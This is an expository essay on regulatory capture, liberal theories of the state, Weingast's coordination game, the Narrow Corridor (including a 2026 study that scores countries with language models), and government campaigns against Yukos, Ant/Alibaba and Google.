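Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states had set for trucks by the early 1930s. Trucks competed best over short distances, so he expected railways to want low limits where their own hauls were short. He expected farmers with trucks to want high limits. The limits for four-wheel trucks followed this pattern and were also higher where the roads were better. These three factors explain about half of the variation between states. For six-wheel trucks they explain only about a quarter, and the effect of road quality is not statistically significant.

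An official who cared only about the public would also allow heavier trucks on better roads, so the test doesn't distinguish capture from public spirit very well. A rule in Texas and Louisiana is stronger evidence of capture. A truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and could therefore compete with the train.

Stigler and Friedman had both learned from Henry Simons, and Stigler once agreed with much of his programme. In a 1952 article for *Fortune*, Stigler called for breaking up the largest companies, which he described as a conservative programme, partly because big business encouraged big government. Later research seems to have made him less convinced. In 1954 Arnold Harberger, another Chicago economist, estimated that monopoly in American manufacturing cost the public only about a tenth of one percent of national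 income. If monopoly did so little harm and firms usually captured their regulators, Simons's remedy did not seem worth its risks.

In his 1962 book, Friedman recalled that Simons came to prefer public ownership of monopolies after seeing how American officials regulated private ones, while Eucken came to prefer regulation after seeing Germany's state railways. Friedman reluctantly concluded that an unregulated private monopoly, where tolerable, might be the least bad of the three options. He reasoned that new technology could undermine a monopolist, but regulators tended to stay and extend their rules to the newcomers. He still supported the antitrust laws then, but by 1999 he had changed his mind. He thought that firms had taken over antitrust enforcement too, and that the country would be better off without the laws.

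Harberger's estimate measures what consumers lose when monopolists charge too much and produce too little. It leaves out monopolists' power over workers and politicians, which was Simons's and Böhm's main reason for wanting competition. The belief that large firms do little harm is also in some tension with the belief that they can take over government agencies.

Capture does not always make an industry more concentrated. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used each day and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. But according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman, also a Chicago economist, argues that large companies can bear the cost of proving a new drug safe more easily than small ones, and that the banking rules of 2010 led many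 small banks to close.

Stigler's general rule was too sweeping. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that regulation is sometimes worse than the problem it addresses but denies that it always is. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, although most of the large ones objected, and closed the Civil Aeronautics Board a few years later. Stigler's best examples are agencies that license firms or set prices year after year. A one-time breakup gives a company's lobbyists far fewer decisions to influence, although someone still has to stop the pieces from merging again.

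Samuel Bagg, a political theorist, shares Stigler's fear of capture but draws a different lesson from it. In *The Dispersion of Power*, Bagg (2024) argues that elections can't deliver popular rule, though they are valuable for preventing the most extreme forms of tyranny, and that democracy is better understood as a way of protecting public power from capture. *Avoiding Capture*, a review of the book, explains that capture is more dangerous in modern states because a faction that controls one can use its sophisticated capabilities. By Bagg's standard, a reform that enlarges the state could still be good if it made it harder for any group to keep control of the state. He has proposed, for example, that juries of randomly chosen citizens oversee officials. Lobbyists, who can spend years cultivating a regulator, would have no way to cultivate jurors before they were selected.

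*The Dispersion of Power* (Bagg 2017), the dissertation on which the book is based, also defends an unconditional basic income. The payment would give workers more bargaining power against employers, and no official could withhold it from someone he disliked. Hayek's worry still applies, because everyone would depend on the same payer. The dissertation also treats power as zero-sum, which contradicts Friedman's view of millionaires. A new millionaire can outbid others for a senator's attention even if he makes no one poorer.

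The review's main criticism is that Bagg looks almost only at domination by the very wealthy. That is a serious gap for anyone worried about the state that disperses power, because generals and ruling parties can capture a state too. The Communist Party that took back China's land, for example, was not a group of rich men.

### Holding a pattern in place

Even an enforcer that nobody could corrupt would face the argument in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick, a Harvard philosopher, asks the reader to pick whatever distribution of wealth seems just and to suppose that it exists. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to a home game. Over the season, a million people gladly pay it:

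1,000,000 × $0.25 = $250,000

In Robert Nozick's example, fans willingly pay to watch Wilt Chamberlain play basketball, and he becomes much richer than the society's chosen distribution of wealth allows, although nobody has done anything wrong. To restore that distribution, the state must either forbid people to spend their money this way or keep taking the money back. Nozick concludes that no pattern of holdings can last without continuous interference in people's lives.

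South Korea's land reform went roughly as Nozick would have predicted. Many farmers sold or rented out their plots despite the legal restrictions, and the government would have had to police private bargains in every village to keep the 1950 distribution intact. But the old landlord class did not come back. Maintaining an exact pattern does require constant interference, as Nozick says, but a state that only wants to prevent very large holdings can ignore almost everything people buy and sell.

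John Rawls, Nozick's colleague and principal target, adopted Meade's idea of a property-owning democracy. His *Justice as Fairness* (2001) contrasts it with a welfare state in which a few people own most of the capital and the government compensates the poor afterwards. Rawls wanted to spread capital and education in advance, so that less would need correcting later. Under this system Chamberlain would pay taxes at rates he knew before he signed the contract, and his heirs would pay tax on what they received. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) says that such taxes should correct the distribution of wealth "gradually and continually", to prevent harmful concentrations of power. Rawls and Nozick disagreed mainly about whether a general tax that people can plan for violates anyone's rights.

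The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that if Chamberlain's fortune gives him power over others, it affects people who never bought a ticket, including some who are not yet born. This is perhaps the most important objection for anyone concerned with power because, if Cohen is right, a large transfer of wealth is not only the business of those who agree to it.

Nozick's theory also protects only property acquired justly, and he accepted that past injustice might justify a good deal of redistribution. The Cojuangcos had bought Luisita with help from public lenders who expected the land to go to small farmers. Enforcing those terms would have meant holding a buyer to an agreement, which even Nozick's minimal state is supposed to do.

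### Why liberals disagree about the state

Most of these writers wanted to protect people from arbitrary masters, but they disagreed about which masters were most dangerous. The political theorist Jacob Levy thinks this disagreement is as old as liberalism. *Rationalism, Pluralism, and the History of Liberal Ideas* (Levy 2016) summarises the argument of his book *Rationalism, Pluralism, and Freedom* (2014). The liberals he calls rationalists fear the local tyranny of families, churches and landlords, and want a central state with equal laws to break it. Those he calls pluralists fear the central state. They value intermediary institutions because people live as they choose within them and can use them to resist the government.

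Each group sees some dangers clearly and overlooks others. Koyama (2015), in *Jacob T. Levy*, a review of the book, gives the example of the *parlements*, the regional high courts of eighteenth-century France. Montesquieu and Voltaire viewed them differently, and both were right. Montesquieu valued them because they had helped to prevent Louis XIV from becoming a despot, while Voltaire saw that one of them had executed Jean Calas, a Protestant, for murdering a son who had in all likelihood killed himself.

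Levy finds similar blind spots in the following century. John Stuart Mill recognised the despotism of husbands over wives but tolerated British rule over distant peoples. Tocqueville understood how associations supported freedom but considered men's authority within the family natural. The historian Lord Acton knew slavery was evil, but during the American Civil War he thought Lincoln's claim of federal supremacy threatened liberty more.

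Levy doesn't think the state can, in general, remove the bad side of groups and keep the good side, because the two have the same source. In a passage Koyama quotes, Levy observes that groups give people the resources to defend themselves against the state, and that group leaders can use the same resources to increase their own power. A church that can hide a dissident from the police, for example, can also make life very hard for a member who leaves. Levy concludes that the tension is "to a large degree irresolvable". He allows for judgments about particular cases but doubts that any theory can combine the virtues of both views without their vices.

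Chandran Kukathas, another political theorist, thinks that abolishing the state would not remove the difficulty. In Liberty Matters' *Liberal Theory's Essential Tension* (2016), he argues that dissenters who leave to form their own community will eventually need laws and a way to enforce them, and will then face dissenters of their own. Levy agrees, and notes that universities and the Catholic Church already behave rather like states towards the smaller groups inside them.

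Particular cases can still be fairly easy. One family controlled ten villages at Luisita, and it is hard to see why a pluralist would have wanted to preserve that control. China in 1950 was harder, because the temples and lineages that might later have resisted collectivisation had often helped landlords dominate villages. A liberal judging the land reform at the time would have had to guess what the Communist Party would do five years later.

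Levy generally leans towards the pluralists but doesn't want to abolish central authority. He hopes that states and groups can check each other, but admits that powerful groups may instead capture the state and use it against their own members and their rivals. He also suspects that the best counterweights to a state will sometimes be groups that are neither fully voluntary nor fully just, because those have the strongest claim on people's loyalty. The Catholic Church in the Philippines, where most members had belonged since infancy and had no vote in choosing their archbishop, acted as such a counterweight in February 1986. When soldiers rebelled against Marcos, the archbishop of Manila asked Catholics over the radio to protect them. Huge crowds filled the streets around the rebels' camps, and Marcos left the country within days.

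## Models of a state both strong and restrained, 1989 to today

Marcos would probably have crushed the soldiers' rebellion of 1986 if nobody else had joined it. Barry Weingast, a political scientist at Stanford University, has studied why people sometimes manage to act together against a ruler but usually don't.

Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, starts from the dilemma that a government strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate its citizens' wealth. The problem is harder for a state that breaks up estates, because it has to take property from some owners and then be unable to take it from anyone else.

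Weingast's answer in that article is federalism. If provinces make most of the economic rules and can't keep out one another's goods, owners can leave a province that mistreats them, so each province has a reason to treat them well. He thinks this helped to protect markets in England and the United States. But it mainly protects people who can move. A family facing land reform could move its money, but a cane worker at Luisita could not take a plot of land to another province. American federalism also helped the slaveholding states to keep the federal government out of their affairs. And federalism works only if the central government respects the provinces' powers, so it doesn't explain why a strong government would restrain itself.

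### England after 1688

England developed a state that was both strong and restrained after the revolution of 1688, according to North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*. The Stuart kings, who ruled for most of the century before it, had often seized money when they could not borrow it. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent interest. He paid the first year's interest but not the principal, then stopped paying interest too, and the lenders were not repaid until 1628. In 1640 his son's government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety. The Crown could also remove judges who ruled against it.

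A king who wants to borrow again has some reason to repay his debts. North and Weingast argue that this was not enough to make kings repay. A king at war may lose his throne if he runs out of money, so he cares much more about having money now than about being able to borrow later.

After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent for new taxes, and Parliament could audit what the government spent. Only a criminal conviction or a vote of both houses could remove a judge. In 1694 the government's creditors formed the Bank of England, which could not lend to the Crown unless Parliament agreed. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would also have had to stop its own payments, so a default would have cut off the next loan. William III accepted these limits partly because Parliament had removed two kings within living memory. He also gained from them, because Parliament gave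 him enough tax revenue to fight France.

The government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, and its yearly spending rose from £1.8 million to £7.9 million. It paid 14 percent interest on its first large long-term loan, in 1693, about 8 percent later in the decade, and 3 percent by 1731, when it owed more than £50 million. Earlier kings, who could seize bullion, had been able to borrow much less. Like Mann's comparison of Britain and Nazi Germany in wartime, this suggests that restraint can increase a state's capacity.

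North and Weingast give several reasons why Parliament didn't use its new position to behave as the kings had. Only the Crown could propose spending and only Parliament could approve it, so a group that wanted a favour at public expense had to win over both. The courts no longer depended on either. Parliament had also abolished the central machinery for enforcing royal decrees in 1641, and many interests would have opposed rebuilding it. Finally, the Whigs, the party closest to London's merchants and financiers, preferred a government that left commerce alone.

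Other economic historians doubt that the new constitution had such quick effects. North and Weingast's series of interest rates begins only in 1693, so it has no rates from before the revolution for comparison. Both 14 percent loans were annuities whose payments ended after sixteen years or when somebody died. Part of each payment returned the lender's capital, so the true interest rate was lower than 14 percent. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British rates stayed high and volatile for about four decades after 1688 and moved with wars and with Dutch rates. Gregory Clark (1996), in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth*, looked at the returns on private land and found no clear break around 1688. He concluded that English property had been secure since at least 1600.

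In *Partisan Politics and Public Debt* (2007), David Stasavage attributes the government's cheap borrowing to party politics. Many Whigs had lent to the government, whereas the Tories drew more support from landowners, who paid much of the tax that serviced the debt. He found that borrowing became dependably cheap only after 1715, when the Whigs began decades in power. If he is right, lenders felt safe mainly because people like them were in charge, and the formal checks were not enough by themselves.

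The evidence on how much the state borrowed holds up better than the evidence on the interest it paid. Its debt of nearly £17 million was far more than the later Stuarts had ever owed, even if lenders charged a lot for it. But this evidence concerns only the security of people with property. Parliament represented wealth holders, and over the following century and a half it passed several thousand enclosure acts, which let the owners of most of a parish's land end their neighbours' rights to graze animals or gather fuel on the commons. The state was scrupulous towards bondholders but could be harsh to cottagers, who had no votes. England after 1688 is therefore a good example of a state both strong and restrained, but not of one that dispersed property.

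### Weingast's game

Parliament could threaten a king only if enough of its supporters would act together. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a problem of coordination among citizens. His game has a ruler and two groups, A and B. The ruler first decides whether to violate the rights of one group, both or neither. Each group then decides whether to resist, without knowing what the other will do. The ruler loses power if both resist, but the violation succeeds if only one does.

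An example with invented numbers illustrates why the ruler has the advantage. Suppose each of the two groups starts with 8 units, the ruler takes 3 from group A, and each group that resists loses 1. If both groups resist, A recovers the 3 units.

| After the ruler takes 3 from A | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Both resist | 7 | 7 |
| Only A resists | 4 | 8 |
| Only B resists | 5 | 7 |
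| Neither resists | 5 | 8 |

B does better by standing aside whatever A does. A expects this and gives in, because resisting alone would leave it with 4 instead of 5. The ruler has robbed A even though the two groups together could have removed him. Robbing both at once would be riskier, because each would gain from resisting if it expected the other to join in. A clever ruler therefore robs one group at a time and may give the other a share.

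B's choice can change if the game repeats every year. Suppose A will never again help B if B stands aside now, so that the ruler can take 3 from B every year from next year onward. Let d be the value today of 1 received next year. B should pay 1 to help A if that is no more than the losses it avoids:

1 ≤ 3d + 3d² + 3d³ + … = 3d / (1 − d)

This holds when d is at least 1/4. If the ruler offers B a bribe of 1, B gives up 2 by helping A, and d must be at least 2/5. People who worry about paying this month's rent value the future less and are easier to bribe, which is one reason a landlord can divide his workers.

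Even patient groups may fail to help each other, because helping makes sense only if each expects help in return. A group that expects to stand alone is right to give in. The outcome in a given country depends on what people believe about one another, particularly whether they agree on what counts as a violation. A constitution can help by defining violations in advance, so that when the ruler commits one, each group knows that others have recognized it too. A rule that covers both groups also helps, because each then partly defends itself when it defends the other.

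The game fits England in the 1680s well. The Crown rewrote the charters of many boroughs to keep its Whig opponents out of Parliament. North and Weingast report that only one of the 104 members these boroughs elected in the middle of the decade was a Whig. Most Tories had stood aside or helped. James II then turned on the Tories as well, and the two parties joined to remove him. The Declaration of Rights that followed listed his offences, which gave both parties a common standard for judging the next king.

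Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, emphasises that constitutions often come out of crises like this. A passage of his on the economics website Econlib gives an American example. John Adams's Federalist party passed a law against seditious writing in 1798 and used it to prosecute opposition editors. Weingast says Adams lost the 1800 election because enough Federalist voters considered their party's use of power illegitimate. The game requires this kind of help from the favoured side. But Adams lost by only eight electoral votes, and some historians attribute that margin to the extra votes the southern states received for their enslaved populations.

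Weingast's game poses a problem for anyone who wants a state to disperse property. A land reform takes from A while B stands aside and collects a share, so in the game it looks just like robbery. The difference has to come from what people have agreed in advance. If both groups accept that nobody may own more than a certain amount, taking the excess isn't a violation, and B has no reason to fear being next. But landlords seldom accept such a rule, and even people who aren't landlords may expect one seizure to lead to others, as two of the dissenting judges did in Japan's land reform case.

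Coordination can also reduce the need for a strong enforcer. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast 2014) studies legal orders in which ordinary people do much of the punishing, for example by refusing to deal with rule-breakers. A public body still has to say what the rules are, but it needs fewer police. Such punishment works best against someone who depends on many independent people.

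### How strong the enforcer should be

The conditions for a strong but restrained enforcer can be put as simple arithmetic. The scheme is this reference's own illustration and does not come from Weingast. Suppose each holder of power has a strength a, and that these strengths add up to S. When the holders try to act together, they can combine only a share c of the total, because some stay out or take bribes. An enforcer of strength E can discipline any one holder, and the holders can still stop it together, if:

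max(a) < E < cS

The values of E that satisfy this form the workable range. With ten holders of strength 10 each and a c of 0.5, the enforcer's strength must be more than 10 and less than 50. If one holder has 60 and eight have 5 each, the total is still 100, but no value of E works, because the enforcer needs more than 60 to discipline the largest holder and the holders can stop it only if it has less than 50.

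| Holders | Largest single opponent | Most the holders can combine | Workable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 10, c = 0.5 | 10 | 50 | 10 to 50 |
| Ten of 10, c = 0.2 | 10 | 20 | 10 to 20 |
| Ten of 10, c = 0.5, three of them in a cartel | 30 | 50 | 30 to 50 |
| One of 60 and eight of 5, c = 0.5 | 60 | 50 | None |

Dividing the condition by S shows that a workable range exists only if the largest holder's share of all power is smaller than c. A society can widen the range by preventing large concentrations of power or by getting better at acting together. Tocqueville's associations can help people act together, even if no single association is strong.

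The last row, the most troubling, describes the situation that most land reformers face. An enforcer of 61 could split the holder of 60 into six holders of 10. The range would then run from 10 to 50, but the enforcer would still have 61, and nobody could make it give up the excess. The American occupation of Japan was in roughly this position, and it ended mostly for reasons that had little to do with land reform.

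There may be a safer way if the small holders help. The eight holders of 5 have 40 between them and can combine 20 of it. With their support, an enforcer of 45 has 65, enough to beat 60. After the break-up the enforcer has only its own 45, and the holders can combine 50 against it. This is a reason for reformers to rely on tenants' organisations and elected land committees, as Japan did in the villages, as well as on police.

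The result depends on who gets the confiscated strength. If the same enforcer keeps the 60, it has a strength of 105, and the remaining holders can muster only 20 together. China's collectivisation moved the countryside in this direction.

The scheme leaves out a great deal. It treats money, soldiers, votes and information as amounts of one substance, although money that can bribe an official may be useless against a tank. It also treats c as fixed, although an enforcer can lower it by banning unions or jailing their leaders. Splitting power among a thousand holders instead of ten would make each one weaker, but a thousand are harder to organise, so extreme dispersal could narrow the range by lowering its upper limit. Nobody can measure these strengths precisely before a fight.

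The scheme also assumes that the holders would use their combined strength only against abuse, but West German industry used its strength against the cartel ban. People with no strength are left out of the sum. Ten slaveholders of equal power would have a wide workable range among themselves, but it would not help the people they enslaved.

### The narrow corridor

The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson have the best-known account of how such a balance develops over time. Their book *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) plots a country's history as a path on a graph, with society's power on the horizontal axis and the state's on the vertical. Liberty lasts only in a corridor where both are strong and roughly balanced. They call the state inside it a Shackled Leviathan, after Hobbes. Above the corridor the state dominates, as in China, and below it the state is too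 weak to protect anyone. Some weak states are Paper Leviathans, with ministries and constitutions that have little effect outside the capital. The Philippine state, which could not disband its vigilantes in 1988, seems to have been somewhat like this.

The corridor widens as the state and society both grow more powerful. To stay in it, each has to keep up with the other, which Acemoglu and Robinson call the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who runs to stay in the same place. For example, if a tax office gets better at tracing income, the press and courts have to get better at examining the tax office. One of their early examples is Athens around 500 BC, where Cleisthenes strengthened the city's institutions and citizens gained the power of ostracism. Once a year they could vote to exile a man for ten years without charging him with anything. Ostracism disciplined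 leading men one at a time, and the citizens who enforced it went home afterwards.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2023) present a formal model in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*. In each period, the state's rulers and society both decide how much to invest in their own strength, which otherwise decays. They then compete for control of the benefits of government. If the state has strength s and society has strength x, whether the state wins depends on the gap, s − x, and on luck.

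The crucial assumption is that extra strength matters most when the two sides are close. On a made-up scale, equal sides each have a 50 percent chance of winning, and one more unit of strength might raise a side's chance to 52.5 percent. For a side that is 30 units behind, the same unit might raise it from 4.7 to 5.2 percent, which may be too little to justify the investment. The weaker side then stops investing and falls further behind. The stronger side can relax too, because it no longer has a serious rival.

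Three kinds of outcome are therefore stable. If the state starts out much stronger than society, society stops competing and the state becomes despotic. If society starts out much stronger, the state stays weak. If they start out close in strength, each keeps investing because the other does, and both end up strong. The state then becomes stronger than a despotic one, which has no competitor. English borrowing after 1688 fits this prediction, at least in direction.

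The model also implies that the same event can have opposite effects in different countries. The threat of war gives every government a reason to build up its army and tax system. Acemoglu and Robinson compare Prussia, where this threat strengthened an already dominant monarchy, with Switzerland, where self-governing communities built a common state while keeping control of it. Strengthening an enforcer may therefore lead citizens to organise in response, or it may make the state so much stronger than they are that they stop trying to control it. A reformer would want to know which is likely before creating a powerful land ministry.

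He can't tell from the theory, which is too vague. It gives neither the corridor's width nor units for the axes, so it is tempting to place a country according to how it turned out. The formal model has exact thresholds, but nobody knows their values for the Philippines. The theory also risks being circular. If society counts as powerful only when it can check the state, then states with powerful societies are restrained by definition.

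The word "society" is the bigger problem for questions about dispersing power. The Cojuangcos and their cane workers both belonged to Philippine society, and so did the Ampatuans and the people they killed. A society can be strong against the state because its landlords are strong. Acemoglu and Robinson recognize that social groups can be oppressive, and they describe a "cage of norms" in which custom and caste restrict people's lives without any help from the state. But a single axis can't distinguish a country with ten thousand independent associations from one with forty armed families. The workable range has the opposite weakness, since it counts the holders of power separately but doesn't explain how their strengths change.

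### Measuring the corridor with language models

The book doesn't plot any country's path, and its axes have never had an agreed measure. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (July 2026), Songhori tried to supply one by using AI models to score countries. He chose twelve, including the United Kingdom, China, Chile, Somalia and India, and used four models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. For each period, usually a decade, a model first listed events and trends that affected the power of the state or society. It then scored the power of each from 0 to 10 against a written scale, with its own earlier scores available. This took about 1,600 requests and cost roughly $15.

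Most of the paths match what readers of the book would expect. In the average across the models, Britain stays in the corridor throughout, China and Iran end up under dominant states, and Chile leaves after the 1973 coup and returns after 1990. The main surprise was Zambia, which Songhori had expected to be a Paper Leviathan. The models put it inside the corridor by 2020 because of its multiparty elections and peaceful changes of government.

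Songhori checked the scores from one model, Claude Opus 4.8, against V-Dem, a large project that combines the judgments of many country experts. He used rank correlations, which run from −1 (opposite movement) to +1 (perfect agreement). The stricter test compared changes from one period to the next, because two series that both rise over two centuries will correlate even if they differ on every particular event. For the power of society, these correlations were positive in eleven of the twelve countries, with a median of about 0.33. Songhori describes the correlations for the power of the state as close to zero for most countries. Their median was about 0.14, but they ranged from −0.33 for Lebanon to 0.79 for Somalia.

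The poor match on the state may be partly due to the V-Dem indicator he chose, which measures how much of its territory a government controls, not what it can do there. Iran in the 1880s already scores near the top, although its government could do very little in most of the country. Scores hardly change for established states, so they cannot reflect the growth of those states' tax offices and schools.

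The agreement on society is weak evidence too. V-Dem's scores are almost certainly in the models' training data, as Songhori acknowledges, so a model may be reproducing the experts' conclusions. Some series are also so short, with only six periods each for Somalia and Zambia, that a correlation of 0.79 could easily arise by chance.

The prompts make it even harder to treat the scores as a test of the theory. They name Acemoglu and Robinson's book and include an instruction to place the country within its framework. In the example that Songhori prints, on Britain between 1829 and 1838, the model's list of events ends with a note that Acemoglu and Robinson treat this as a period when Britain was moving within the corridor. The model then uses that list to score the period, so the score may simply repeat the book's judgment.

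Agreement among the four models doesn't remove this problem, since all of them were probably trained on the book and much of the commentary on it. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their overall agreement about changes was 0.68 for the state. The paper gives 0.70 for society in one place and 0.66 in another. Agreement was 0.16 for the Indian state. Researchers usually treat values between 0.67 and 0.8 as good enough only for tentative conclusions.

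Songhori also translated the prompts for five countries into a local language, and the scores changed by about half a point or less. But the models often still reasoned in English, so the translation may have changed little more than the wording of the question. He presents the method as a cheap first pass that shows experts where to look, which seems reasonable. To test the theory, a researcher would need to hide the names of the country and the book, score each country's history only up to a certain decade, and see whether its position predicts how free its people were in the next decade.

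## Governments against oligarchs and technology companies, 2000 to today

How a state treats a powerful company gives some indication of whether its citizens could still stop the state. Since 2000, Russia, China, the United States and the European Union have all acted against very large companies and their owners. These cases can be compared by asking whether the government applied a general rule or singled out one owner, whether an independent court could have reversed the decision, and who ended up with the assets or with control of them.

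| Campaign | Rule | Independent court able to reverse it | Who gained assets or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: Yukos, 2003–07 | General tax law, enforced selectively | None in Russia | Mainly Rosneft, a state oil company |
| China: Ant and Alibaba, 2020–23 | General lending and competition rules, enforced suddenly | None | Rivals gained merchants, and the state gained board seats |
| United States: Google and Meta, from 2020 | General competition law | Yes | Almost nobody so far |
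| European Union: Digital Markets Act, from 2024 | Duties for all companies above published thresholds | Yes | Rivals and users gained rights, and the owners kept their platforms |

### Yukos

In the 1990s the Russian state struggled to collect its taxes and often paid soldiers and teachers months late. A few businessmen, soon known as oligarchs, bought some of the state's best companies very cheaply. In late 1995 the government borrowed from private banks and put up shares in state companies as security. It never repaid the loans, and the banks then sold the shares, usually to themselves. Menatep, Mikhail Khodorkovsky's bank, got 78 percent of the oil company Yukos for about $310 million, after the organisers disqualified a rival group that wanted to bid more. The oligarchs helped pay for President Boris Yeltsin's re-election in 1996, and two of them controlled major television channels.

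When Vladimir Putin became president in 2000, there was a case for curbing the oligarchs, and doing so was popular. Within about a year, the two oligarchs who owned major television channels had lost them and left the country. By most accounts, Putin told the others in July 2000 that he would leave their property alone if they stayed out of politics. This rule was unwritten, and only Putin could decide who had broken it.

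Khodorkovsky funded opposition parties, lobbied against higher oil taxes and, in front of television cameras, complained to Putin about corruption. On October 25, 2003, armed agents arrested him on his plane in Siberia. The tax ministry billed Yukos about $3.5 billion for the year 2000, then billed it for later years until the claims exceeded $20 billion. On December 19, 2004, the state auctioned the subsidiary that produced about 60 percent of the company's oil. An unknown firm less than two weeks old won with a bid of about $9.4 billion, and Rosneft bought that firm within days. Rosneft's chairman, Igor Sechin, was also a deputy head of Putin's staff. After Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, Rosneft acquired most of what was left.

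The government's defence was that Yukos had cheated on its taxes, and this was at least partly true. Yukos sold oil cheaply to shell companies in low-tax regions, which resold it at the market price, so the profit appeared where taxes were lowest. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that officials could reasonably treat these companies as shams, and it did not find that the state had misused the proceedings to destroy Yukos. But it found that the company had too little time to prepare its defence, that some penalties were retroactive, and that the state had collected the money faster than necessary.

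An arbitration tribunal in The Hague went further in 2014, concluding that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets. It awarded the majority shareholders $50 billion, after reducing their damages by a quarter because of the company's tax abuses. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge to the award in October 2025. Russia has refused to pay, and no foreign court could return the oil fields to the shareholders.

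Sibneft, another oil company, had used similar tax schemes, but its main owner, Roman Abramovich, stayed on good terms with Putin. In 2005 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom bought Sibneft for about $13 billion. Both oil companies ended up with the state, but Abramovich made a fortune while Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. The oligarchs survived as a class, but they now kept their property only as long as Putin allowed it. Opposition parties lost Khodorkovsky, one of their few rich backers, as Friedman would have predicted.

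### Ant and Alibaba

China's campaign against its technology companies began with a lending business that probably needed stricter rules. By mid-2020 Ant Group, a finance company that Jack Ma controlled, had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans. Only about 2 percent of its lending was on its own books. Banks supplied nearly all the rest, so Ant earned fees for arranging loans while the banks bore most of the losses if borrowers didn't repay.

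On October 24, 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of Ant Group, told an audience in Shanghai that Chinese banks behaved like pawnshops. On November 2 regulators summoned him and published draft rules requiring online lenders to supply at least 30 percent of any loan they made jointly with a bank. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's listing, two days before trading was due to start. The listing would have raised more than $34 billion, the most in history. The 30 percent rule covered every online lender, but the securities regulator had approved the listing only about two weeks earlier, and Ant's business had not changed since.

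In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba, the online shopping company that Ma had co-founded, for stopping merchants from selling on rival sites. It set the fine at 4 percent of the company's domestic sales in 2019:

0.04 × 455.7 billion ≈ 18.2 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion

Merchants had complained about this for years, and European or American officials would probably have objected too. But the investigation took less than four months, and Alibaba accepted the fine without going to court. An appeal would have had little chance, since in 2017 China's chief justice had denounced judicial independence as a mistaken Western idea.

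The campaign did disperse some private power. JD.com, a rival, won 1 billion yuan in damages from Alibaba over the same practice. Pinduoduo, a newer shopping company, grew so fast that its parent was briefly worth more than Alibaba in late 2023. A reorganisation in January 2023 cut Ma's share of the votes in Ant from more than half to about 6 percent and left no single owner in control of the company.

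The state also gained control for itself, at very little cost. In April 2021 a firm belonging to three state bodies bought 1 percent of the main Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The firm paid about 2 million yuan and could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. Officials made similar arrangements at the social media company Weibo and at one of Alibaba's media businesses. Small stakes like these, often called golden shares, give the state a say over content and senior appointments. The private shareholders keep almost all the profits, so they have less reason to object than Khodorkovsky had.

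The government eased the pressure after economic growth slowed and private investment weakened. In July 2023 it fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan, which investors took as a sign that the investigation was over. In February 2025 Xi Jinping, the country's leader, invited Ma to a televised meeting with entrepreneurs. A law promising private companies equal treatment took effect that May. No court or election forced the government to relent, and none could stop it from putting pressure on companies again.

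### Google and Meta

The American government has had to go through the courts to restrain Google. The Justice Department sued over internet search in October 2020, near the end of Donald Trump's first term as president, won under Joe Biden and argued about the remedy after Trump's return. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally protected its monopoly through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones. Nylen reports in *Google to appeal U.S. court ruling of illegal monopoly in search* that Google pays more than $20 billion a year for these deals.

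In September 2025 Judge Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or its Android operating system. He banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some raw search data with competitors, according to Verdict's *US government appeals remedy in Google search antitrust case*. Google may still pay to be the default search engine, but the deals must be rebid every year. A few months later, Nylen reported that the company's shares had risen 56 percent since the decision.

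The order took effect on February 3, 2026, but rivals got nothing from it at first. In May, a technical committee had not yet settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies counted as competitors, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). At the end of October, Mehta was still worried about the delay, Koenig reported in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (2026).

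Both sides have appealed. Google argues that Apple chose the better product and that AI companies such as OpenAI don't need its data. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' warning that Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". This seems to me the best argument against a mild remedy, because a company that keeps the profits of an illegal monopoly can use them to win the next market.

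A second case, from January 2023, concerned the software that sells advertising space on websites. Websites manage this space with a program called an ad server, which offers it on an exchange where advertisers bid almost instantly. Google owned the dominant ad server and the dominant exchange, AdX. Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had illegally tied the two, but in September 2026 she declined to make it sell AdX. National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* quotes her view that structural remedies were "neither realistic nor needed". She relied on an appeals court's Microsoft decision, which allows a break-up only if there is a significant causal connection between the illegal conduct and the monopoly. Google had also gained its position by lawful means.

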